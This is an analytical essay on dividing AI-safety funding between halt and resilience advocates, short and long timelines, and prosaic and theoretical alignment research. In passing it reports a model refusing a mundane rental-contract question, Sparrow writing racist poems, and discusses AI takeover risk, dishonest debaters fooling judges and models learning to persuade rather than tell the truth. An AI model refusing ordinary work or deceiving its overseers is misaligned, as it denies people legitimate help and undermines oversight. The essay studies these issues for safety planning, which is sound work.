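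Like a loan or a bet, the shared project needs someone to enforce the agreement. Suppose both teams value it at 0.4 units per dollar, so each gets 40 million units if both contribute everything. If only the halt team contributes, the resilience team gets 50 million units from its own projects and 20 million from the shared one. The halt team also gets 20 million from the shared project but loses 25 million to the harm it sees in the resilience team's projects, which leaves it at −5 million. Each team does better by keeping its money whatever the other does, and if both keep it they return to 25 million each. Two independent foundations could easily end up with that result, whereas a single foundation can commit the money itself.

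### Vetoes, bans and blended estimates

The table compares some ways of handling the conflict, on the assumption that each team also has a harmless second choice, which it values at 0.6 units per dollar and the other team values at zero.

| Arrangement | Result for each team |
|---|---|
| Separate budgets without restrictions | 25 million units |
| Each team vetoes the other's projects, and the money stays unspent | 0 |
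| The foundation bans opposed spending, and each team funds its second choice | 30 million units |
| Both teams fund a shared project worth 0.4 units per dollar | 40 million units |

A veto protects each team from the other but can easily produce deadlock. Kapoor and Narayanan think this has happened to resilience policy in the United States, and they blame the government's weak response partly on veto points that have accumulated over decades.

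Who gains from a deadlock depends on what happens by default. Under the agreement that MIRI describes, the United States and China would initially govern by unanimous consent, but large training runs would already be illegal, so a disagreement about loosening the rules would leave the ban in place. If a foundation's two teams block each other's grants, AI companies carry on building, so the halt team has more to fear from a deadlock. The treaty draft on the book's website gives no single country a veto. A council of 15 would decide most matters by majority, though it would need two-thirds to exempt activities such as medical AI from the limits. A foundation with only two teams could not settle disputes this way, because neither team would have a majority.

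Vetoes also encourage exaggeration, because a team loses nothing by calling a rival's project dangerous. The halt team could block every grant for open-weight models until the resilience team agreed to pay for a treaty campaign. The foundation could discourage this by charging for each veto. Suppose the resilience team proposes a $4 million project, and the halt team sincerely values it at −0.5 units per dollar. Blocking it would prevent 2 million units of harm, so the halt team should be willing to return up to $2 million of its own budget to the foundation. Claiming a greater harm wouldn't make the veto cheaper. The resilience team shouldn't receive the money, because it could then profit by proposing projects it knew the halt team would hate.

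With a ban on opposed spending, the foundation decides in advance which kinds of project neither team may fund. Deadlock is less likely because the teams don't have to agree, and both gain if their second choices are worth more than half as much as their first. But if the foundation relies on the teams' complaints to decide what to ban, a team can still gain by exaggerating them.

An even-handed ban can also hurt one team much more than the other. Suppose the foundation refuses to fund either open-weight models or campaigns for a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect three of their four groups of resilience policies to help whatever happens with AI, so the resilience team would still have plenty to do. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting with smaller steps that keep the option of a halt open, because they think the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". Their supporters might see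 little value in any alternative to campaigning for a halt.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise policymakers to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Yet the fourth group on their list includes open model releases, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is possible with funding or regulation, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

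Joint projects give the teams less reason to exaggerate harm, provided that each team keeps its own budget if talks fail. A team that claims its rival's spending does it great harm also admits that it needs a deal, which weakens its position. It has more to gain by pretending to dislike the shared project so that the other team will offer better terms. This pretense can still make the talks fail, but the money still gets spent because the teams return to their separate budgets.

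A compromise doesn't always produce a project that both sides like. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. It would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. People who want a halt could object that companies would still be building superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters could object to the controls needed to verify the deal. Both teams might rate such a plan below 0.25 units per dollar.

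A blended estimate that counts the harms can't deadlock. If the foundation has a 50% credence in each view, it values either team's projects at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 units per dollar, so it would also choose any shared project worth more than that. If its credence in the resilience view rises to 70%, the halt team's projects are worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05 units per dollar. Separate budgets based on credence would still give the halt team $30 million for work that the foundation expects to do more harm than good. This objection to separate budgets is stronger than the usual one, that they fund some projects that do less good than others.

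But a blended estimate can reward exaggeration even more than a veto does. If the halt team persuades the foundation to score the resilience projects at −2 by the halt team's standards, their blended value at equal credences falls from 0.25 to −0.5, and the halt team gets all the money. To prevent this, the foundation would have to estimate the harms itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can do this for AI policy, because there are no comparable past cases or precise models to base probabilities on, and even the direction of a policy's effects is uncertain. They have a point here, because a team's projects in this example switch from harmful to beneficial when the foundation's credence in its view passes one-third, and a foundation could easily be unsure whether its credence is above or below that.

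### What people from opposed camps agree on

In July 2025 some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop trying to find strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised when they failed. They and their co-authors published their shared positions in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. These include the following:

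- Alignment is unsolved, and research on it deserves investment. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not rely on alignment as the only defence.
- Today's AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
- Companies should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
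- Rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous if they happened in secret, so governments should watch for them.

A foundation that mainly funds alignment research faces less of this conflict, since both groups want more of that research. Narayanan and Kapoor also call research funding an area where "compromise is healthy", and would like more studies of how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. The two groups disagree much more about campaigns to change the law.

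The *AI 2027* group is less opposed to Narayanan and Kapoor than Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI are, though MIRI shares some of Narayanan and Kapoor's aims. MIRI's draft agreement would protect whistleblowers, and MIRI hopes a halt would give the world time to make critical infrastructure more resilient.

People who want a halt may still think audits achieve little. Suppose the halt team values them at 0.1 units per dollar and the resilience team at 0.6. If both teams spent all their money on audits, the halt team would get only 10 million units, less than the 25 million it gets from separate budgets. But the resilience team could put its whole $50 million into audits while the halt team contributed $25 million and spent its other $25 million on its own projects. The halt team would then get 7.5 million units from the audits and 25 million from its own work. The resilience team would get 45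 million from the audits and lose 12.5 million to the halt team's projects. Both would end up with 32.5 million.

Agreement between opponents doesn't make a claim true. *Common Ground* also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious. Its policy proposals should hold up better, because they were chosen to make sense whether AI progress is fast or slow. But when Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject, they had yet to see concrete US federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers.

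## Should money be divided between short and long timelines?

People who agree about which AI policies do harm may still disagree about spending because they expect transformative AI at different dates. A funder can account for this by calculating each project's expected value across all the dates. For each date, it multiplies three numbers: the probability that transformative AI arrives then, the leverage of that scenario (how much good a well-spent million dollars does if it comes true), and the project's effect relative to that of a well-chosen project. It then adds up the products to get the project's expected value.

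Suppose a funder considers three dates and uses these invented figures:

| Arrival | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 8 | 2.00 | 51% |
| 2035 | 45% | 3 | 1.35 | 34% |
| 2045 | 30% | 2 | 0.60 | 15% |

The last column assumes that each date needs its own kind of work and that returns are logarithmic. Arrival in 2028 is the least likely of the three, but it gets half the money because each dollar does so much more good in that case. A project's worth depends on how effective it would be at each date. An emergency plan that was fully effective in 2028, a fifth as effective in 2035 and useless in 2045 would be worth 2 × 1 + 1.35 × 0.2 = 2.27 units per million dollars.

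### Forecasts in late 2026

Some prominent forecasters now expect very powerful AI within about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI systems will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would prefer them to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, mostly because of AI.

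Other forecasts are later, including the one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In an August interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038, though he couldn't rule out the next nine months.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best humans | 2027 |
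| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Ord, August 2026 | AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science | 2038 |
| Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

These dates refer to different milestones, so some of the gaps between them don't reflect real disagreement. Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. However, a good record over 18 months doesn't show who is right about the remaining obstacles.

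Individual forecasters are also very unsure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when AI would be able to replace a company's software engineers. Lifland put a 10% chance on this happening by June 2027 and a 10% chance on it happening after October 2070.

Ord thinks everyone should be about this unsure. He argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and the experts' ranges are themselves wide. In March 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. A funder who prepared only for the most likely term would probably prepare for the wrong one.

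If Ord is right, separate budgets for short and long timelines would represent scenarios that the same person considers possible, and people usually handle such scenarios with a single probability distribution.

### Work that can wait and work that can't

People who favour short timelines point out that few others are preparing for them, so each extra person or dollar makes more difference. They also think a rushed transition is more likely to end with AI systems taking control from humans. If AI is decades away, a funder can do much of the relevant work later, but if it arrives in 2028, any work unfinished by then will come too late.

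Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor reply in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that long-timelines work loses some of its value if a funder postpones all of it. School students reached by a programme need years to become useful researchers, and junior politicians need years to reach more powerful offices. An AI safety community in China would also take a long time to build. If such a community grew by 20% a year, starting it two years later would leave it about 31% smaller on any date after that.

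Money is easier to save for later. A funder can invest it until 2034, but spending it then won't immediately produce a community that takes ten years to grow. The argument from delay therefore supports saving some of the money meant for later dates while starting the slowest projects now.

Some of Ord's own slow projects have succeeded. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. He also worked out how much the risk of early AI should discourage him from writing another book. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

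With the November forecasts, the discount is much larger. A funder who gives transformative AI a 50% chance before 2028, and thinks the book would be useless afterwards, should cut the book's value by at least half. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so the book could still be the best choice. But he concedes that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time.

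### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Preventing a takeover could also be worth more in some scenarios than in others. MacAskill and Taylor divide the good a project might do into two kinds:

- **Takeover impact** is the cut in the probability of an AI takeover, multiplied by how valuable the future would be without one.
- **Trajectory impact** is the improvement in a future without a takeover, multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover. Preventing a small group from seizing power with AI's help would be an example.

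Suppose the risk of takeover is 30% and a future without one is worth 50 units. A project that cuts the risk by 2 percentage points gains 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit. Another project raises the value of that future from 50 to 52 units, which gains 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 units. If the risk were 60%, the first project would still gain 1 unit, but the second would gain only 0.8. MacAskill and Taylor think takeover is less likely if AI comes later, so they tentatively advise people doing trajectory work to focus on scenarios where AI arrives around 2045.

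For takeover work, they estimated how good the future would be if AI research became fully automated by each of three dates. They each multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group gains control of nearly everything, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values have power, and that those people reflect and bargain well. A score of 1 would mean a near-best future.

| Full automation by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
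|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows the gap but leaves 2035 ahead. Early arrival scores worse mainly because it makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, and late arrival mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence.

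Preventing a takeover is thus about 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. A project that would cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger cut. They doubt that funders can, because a young field can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before 2028. With more time, money could also pay for large numbers of AI workers that people can control. They therefore advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on dates nearer 2035.

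This advice leaves out how likely each date is. A funder who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should prefer the later date only if its money would cut the risk about 1.3 to 1.55 times as much in 2035. That may be true, but the November forecasts raise the standard long-timelines projects have to meet.

MacAskill and Taylor call several of their estimates "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. Their more lasting point is that a funder shouldn't assume that preventing a takeover is equally valuable whenever it happens.

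That point means people who agree on every forecast could still favour different dates because their values differ. A funder that cares mainly about saving the lives of people alive today has little reason to use these scores, while one that cares about the long-term future has to judge which values and governments would make that future good.

### How dangerous is each date?

The answer can also depend on how hard a funder thinks alignment is. Suppose extra effort helps most when success and failure are about equally likely, and little when either is almost certain. A standard model of this is the S-shaped logistic curve, on which the benefit of a little more effort is proportional to the risk of catastrophe multiplied by the chance of avoiding it.

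The table shows how two people who both give early arrival a 25% chance would divide the money if returns were logarithmic and each period needed its own work.

| Person | Risk of catastrophe if AI comes early | Risk if it comes late | Share for early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 2% | 73% |
| Pessimist | 95% | 60% | 6% |

The optimist thinks the world will probably be fine if it has time to prepare, and therefore that most of the preventable danger comes from AI arriving early. The pessimist thinks an early arrival is nearly hopeless and would rather improve the odds where success is still possible. They disagree about where effort can reduce the risk, not about when AI will arrive, so a foundation that budgeted for each arrival date in proportion to its probability would satisfy neither of them.

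### Hedging or betting

Ord recommends hedging against AI arriving early by giving that possibility somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may hedge so much that they are betting on AI coming soon. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing, and he urges funders to think about the shape of the whole portfolio.

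He also warns against assuming that a later transition would happen in a world like today's. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and people who warned of early upheaval may have lost credibility. A campaign that depends on the present government or on contacts at today's leading companies could lose much of its value by then.

The 80,000 Hours page for Ord's August interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists choosing a plan that "minimises regret rather than maximises impact" as a mistake. A funder who dreads having done too little before an early catastrophe could easily make it. In Ord's book example, he has a one-in-five chance of regretting the book, but it may still be the best use of his time.

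### The Short Timelines Special Projects team

Coefficient Giving comes closest to giving one timeline separate treatment. Claire Zabel launched its Short Timelines Special Projects team in 2025. A job advertisement from that November, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, describes the team's focus as projects that would help if transformative AI arrived before most of the people involved understood how fast it was advancing.

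According to Coefficient Giving's 2026 advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the team's mission is to make sure that if money can improve outcomes in a world of short timelines, it does. Staff make grants, do research, help start organisations, recruit people for important jobs and work with companies. They concentrate on projects that Coefficient Giving's other teams don't cover well enough.

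The other AI teams specialise in subjects such as technical safety and policy, and Coefficient Giving says they "hedge across different possible timelines". It has not announced a matching team for long timelines. So it has a general AI portfolio and a team that looks for what that portfolio would miss if timelines are short, rather than separate budgets for short and long timelines.

The team has its own head, staff and remit, but Coefficient Giving has not said publicly that the team has its own budget. The two advertisements give grantmaking totals for the technical safety and AI governance teams, such as over $140 million for governance in 2025, but none for the short-timelines team. Its mission also suggests that it can ask for money whenever it finds a good use for it, rather than having a fixed share to spend by its own standards.

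A fixed share of the money might not change much, because staff are scarcer than money. When Coefficient Giving began hiring for five teams in spring 2026, it said it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate, and that each grantmaker was responsible for over $10 million a year on average. If it moves five grantmakers to short-timelines work, it may give up more than $50 million a year in other grants. Reserving staff for one scenario therefore does much of what a separate budget would do.

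The 2025 advertisement also says that a new chief of staff might, for example, write a memo on how much of the division's work is a bet on short timelines and how the division could increase or decrease that share. A funder needs this kind of estimate before it can tell which scenario, if any, needs a protected budget.

### What would a separate budget add?

A team that plans for one date can use details that are lost when forecasts for different dates are averaged. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States, rather than China, wins the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 95% if AI research is automated by 2027 and 50% if that takes until 2045. The average is about 73%, but a plan based on that figure would fit neither case. Someone planning for 2027 can assume that a leading American company will probably build AGI first and that governments will have had little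 time to adapt. That planner might write emergency procedures for leading American companies now.

This is a good reason to have specialists in each scenario, much as Ngo recommends making plans before combining them, but a weaker reason to give those specialists a fixed sum. The funder can still use the probability of each timeline to compare their projects with everything else it might fund.

A fixed sum would do more to protect slow projects from swings in opinion. In the invented example at the start, if the funder's probability for 2028 rises from 25% to 50% and the probabilities for the other two dates shrink in proportion, the share of money for 2028 rises from 51% to 75%. With a budget of $100 million a year, the funder would take about $25 million from work for later dates, perhaps when a doctoral student it supports is halfway through a programme.

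Forecasts have swung by this much before. Lifland's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of serious errors in press coverage of its changing forecasts, including a *Guardian* article about a delay. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. Even so, the November evidence surprised the group. In August its most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as METR's figures implied at less than 4%.

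Some of the movement in timeline forecasts comes from the models themselves. METR found that changing a single uncertain setting in the AI Futures Project's earlier model could move the predicted date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. A funder who rearranged its grants whenever such a model changed would waste a lot of effort.

But opinion may also swing in response to real evidence. A funder should react less to each change in a forecast if such changes usually reverse, but otherwise it loses something by ignoring them. A fixed share for short timelines set in late 2025 would have looked increasingly out of date as the forecasts moved earlier during 2026. Funders would lose less if they protected slow projects by promising them money for several years and let the latest forecasts guide only new grants.

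Separate budgets also discourage projects that are useful no matter when AI arrives. The table below uses the same probabilities and leverage as the example at the start. The middle columns compare each project's effect with that of a well-chosen project for that arrival date.

| Project | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | Worth per million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.27 |
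| Training doctoral students | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Better tests for deception in AI models | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.77 |

A team planning for 2028 would choose the emergency plans, and a team planning for the later dates would choose the students. Neither would choose the tests, which aren't the best project for any one date but are worth the most overall. If each team had $5 million, together they would produce about 20 units of good, while spending the full $10 million on the tests would produce almost 28.

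Projects worth funding under both short and long timelines seem to be common. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of its work is worth doing even under long timelines. A funder would therefore do better to pay for broadly useful work first and ask specialists to find valuable projects that suit only one date. Coefficient Giving does something close to this for short timelines. A funder who shares Ord's forecast would have good reason to ask someone to find projects that suit only dates after 2035, but a funder who accepts the November forecasts would have much less reason to do so.

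## Should money be divided between prosaic and theoretical alignment research?

A funder could settle on a timeline and still not know how to divide its money between prosaic and theoretical research. People with short timelines may favour prosaic research because experiments on today's models give results soon. Yet Geoffrey Irving, who thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, has co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that is betting heavily on theory. He knows the experimental side well, having trained models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, but he doubts that experiments on present models reveal enough about systems smarter than people.

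### Why experimenters trust experiments

In a 2026 interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, Irving described how the leading AI companies hope to align superintelligence. They try to give a model a good character, use models to help supervise the training of stronger ones, and watch closely for bad behaviour so that they can correct it.

This approach is attractive mainly because researchers soon find out whether a method works. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, releasing more capable models gradually, with stronger safeguards each time, exposes problems early and provides concrete evidence about what works in practice.

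Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, made a similar choice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks to trying to solve problems directly and measuring progress with experiments. A sympathetic review, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, cites research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that people were testing it. The reviewer thinks it showed that a simple technique, adjusting a model's internal activity and observing the effect, can reveal behaviour that more elaborate methods miss.

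Experimenters also tend to expect good behaviour to carry over to new situations. Irving recalls that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already held this view in about 2018, when both worked at OpenAI. Irving is less confident in it, partly because of his work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, around 2022. The team trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, then trained it on poetry. It still answered the questions properly, but it would also write racist poems.

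Reed objected that a much more capable model would surely see that the rule covers poems too. Irving agreed that better models probably generalise better, but said they still make many mistakes. He said a recent Claude model had refused to help him with a mundane question about his rental contract because it suspected a cyberattack. This is fairly weak evidence about superintelligence, since an overcautious refusal is a different fault from a hidden bad motive.

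### Why theorists don't

Irving worries mainly that nearly all the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people at many things, so people can often judge their work. He thinks the companies' approach could succeed but that nobody has a "strong argument" that it will keep working once models pass human ability.

He compares the problem to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong player. Similarly, a model trained to satisfy human judges could learn what convinces them instead of what is true.

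Some researchers hope to help the judges through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and the honest one has the advantage. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the idea by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several flaws in the rules but then found one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side could locate. If the honest debater said there must be a mistake, the dishonest one could ask where it was.

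Irving thinks other ways of supervising superintelligence may well have the same problem. Experiments on current models can't show how serious it would be, because these models' accuracy collapses after a few turns of debate, while a superintelligent model could presumably stay accurate for much longer.

Theorists can describe such a model mathematically without building it. They might assume that it has many powerful but fallible rules of thumb, then ask whether a certain form of debate would still reward honest answers. One possible result is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough data and training. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either, but hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions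 and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

The lack of a strong argument is a problem for theorists too. Irving says that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any of the proposed methods of supervision would work for superintelligence. If somebody did, the proof might not apply to real systems. Theory therefore isn't the safer choice, but it may reveal failures that experiments currently can't. Irving thinks the companies rely on experiments because experiments have worked so well for them, and that the companies may be right. He says "we should take both of those bets," which is a good reason to fund both kinds of research but doesn't settle how much each should get.

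### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. As of September 2026, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. These totals cover much more than alignment research. For 2024, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) counted only about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects.

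The table shows three of Coefficient Giving's recent grants and a separate fund led by the British government.

| Recipient or fund | Amount | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, including $52 million with conditions | Theory combined with experiments |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10 million at first | Mathematicians working on AI safety |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Technical research, including how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control |
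| The Alignment Project | £27 million from several funders | 60 projects in its first round, many of them theoretical |

Resolution's grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has ever made for AI safety. Resolution can count on $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. These conditions test whether Resolution can use the money, but not whether its theories are good.

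The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, argues in Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026) that "we don't have the right ideas yet" for safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working without knowing the answers. He announced his institute in September, and its first full research semester will begin in January 2027. It plans to publish some ideas in lecture notes and blogs without waiting for peer review.

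UK AISI announced the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million). The topics range from cryptography and game theory to cognitive science, and most grants have been between £50,000 and £1 million.

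Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Alignment Project describes setting aside a fixed share for theory. Coefficient Giving considers grants individually, and a typical one now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A grantmaker who believes in theory therefore usually has to convince only one colleague, which provides some of the freedom of a separate budget. Coefficient Giving approved the money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation.

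Theorists who applied to the Alignment Project competed for funding with all other applicants. UK AISI received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed in depth. However, the fund leans towards neglected subjects, since *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately concentrates on areas that its authors think the AI safety community underrates.

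OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution comes closer to funding a rival view, because the money went to a kind of research OpenAI mostly doesn't do itself, and OpenAI had no say in which projects it would support. Much of OpenAI's own alignment research depends on building and releasing models, but the company says outside theory could matter a great deal if today's methods stop working as models grow. The sum is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

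### Can a funder tell the two apart?

A funder that reserved money for theory would have to decide what counts as theory. If the grants to Resolution and Tsimerman's institute count in full, they make up at most 17% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. If half of Resolution's work turns out to be experimental, the figure falls to 9%. A funder with a 15% target could meet or miss it depending on how it classified one grant. Applicants would also have a reason to add theorems to an experimental proposal.

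Resolution deliberately combines prosaic and theoretical research. It calls its research a portfolio of bets, any of which may fail. These include learning theory, which studies how neural networks learn, and complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. They also include research on "personas", the groups of personality traits that models pick up from human writing. Experimenters found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to express admiration for dictators. Irving wants a mathematical account of such links between traits, so that researchers can keep a model's good traits together as it grows more capable.

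The history of debate shows how closely theoretical and prosaic work are connected. People proposed debate partly on theoretical grounds, Barnes found its hardest problem by experiment, and theorists can now describe that problem on paper and look for a solution. They could then test a solution on a small scale by giving weak models questions that reproduce the problem. With separate budgets, each of these steps might need approval from a different team.

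Resolution gives specialists some independence. A handful of research directors will have substantial control over their projects and hiring, though all report to Irving. This lets someone with an unusual approach develop it fully, while the organisation can still move money and ideas between groups.

The distinction between prosaic and theoretical research also doesn't show how soon work is likely to produce results. Anthropic's interpretability team spent much of its history trying to understand fully how neural networks work, a long-term project even though it involved experiments on real models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and the team is needed to investigate misbehaving models and catch problems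 that don't show up in what a model writes.

Some researchers think the long-term project still looks promising. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of a much-studied early image model were easy to understand, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire hypothesizes that the difficulty came mostly from the model's design. After ordinary improvements to that design, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the same holds for large language models, as Cammarata believes, two leading teams may have shifted away from trying to explain networks fully just as it was getting easier.

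A budget for theory would not have protected this work. A funder worried about losing slow research should look at how long a project needs, regardless of whether it involves proofs or experiments.

### AI systems that prove theorems

Recent progress in AI gives funders a reason to reconsider any split they chose a year or two ago. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, acknowledges that AI models can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental research because computers can check proofs, and AI systems are best at tasks whose answers can be checked. Resolution therefore plans to spend heavily on computing as well as on staff.

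Alignment theory is harder to automate than work on a well-known mathematical problem, though. Mathematicians agree on what would count as solving a famous conjecture, but there is no agreed mathematical definition of an honest or safe AI system. An AI system could give a flawless proof about a bad definition without making anyone safer. Resolution admits that AI systems can't yet match the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving, and that mistakes of judgement can be very hard to catch. It expects people and AI systems to develop its theories together, rather than people giving AI systems a list of problems to solve alone.

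AI is also speeding up experiments. Programming agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and can now run many experiments automatically, so theory gains an advantage only if AI speeds it up more.

Even then, theory's best share of the money may not change. In the earlier $100 million example, theory gets 56% if returns are logarithmic. That share would stay the same if AI made each dollar spent on theory go ten times as far and did nothing for prosaic research, because a tenfold gain in efficiency would add the same amount of good however large theory's budget was. But if ten times the money does twice as much good, as Karnofsky guessed, the same gain raises theory's share from 59% to 79%.

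The result is different if AI allows theorists to finish before superintelligence arrives. Suppose it doubles the chance that their work will be ready in time, and so doubles the good they can expect to do if their view is right. Theory's share then rises from 56% to 72%, even with logarithmic returns. A funder should therefore ask theorists which results they can finish in time only with AI's help, and give less weight to how many proofs they produce.

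### A protected share for theory

Supporters of a protected share can point out that slow research does badly in yearly comparisons. Suppose a funder can spend $2 million a year for five years on one of two projects. The prosaic project produces 3 units of good each year, or 15 in total. The theoretical project has a 20% chance of producing 100 units at the end of the fifth year and otherwise produces nothing, so its expected value is 20 units, which makes it the better choice. But a funder that compares results every year will see 3 units from the prosaic project and none from the theoretical one in each of the first four years, and may well cancel the theoretical project before the fifth.

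Institutions can have the same bias. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company partly because they think that safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches and that urgent work on present models draws people away from everything else. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which criticizes DeepMind's new approach, accepts that it is hard to persuade people of the value of slow work towards real understanding when timelines are short.

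Quick feedback can also be misleading. Researchers who can't measure safety directly have to measure something simpler, such as how often a model cheats on test problems. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* warns that the harder people work to improve such a measure, the more likely it is to drift from their real goal. A team could report progress every quarter while learning little about superintelligence.

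A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and suggested, as a deliberate provocation, that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have achieved less if they had only considered plans that would work within ten years. But people remember them because they succeeded. A funder would also need to know how many other scientists followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing important, which their example doesn't show.

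A funder can also protect slow research without reserving a share for it. In the five-year example, it only has to judge the projects by their expected future results instead of their past results. If the theory still has a 20% chance of success after four years, spending the last $2 million on it yields 20 expected units, compared with 3 from the prosaic project. A five-year grant would keep the funder from forgetting this.

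The funder could do better still by setting a checkpoint after two years to see whether the theorists have proved a certain intermediate result. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance they will have done so if their approach is going to work, and a 30% chance if it isn't.

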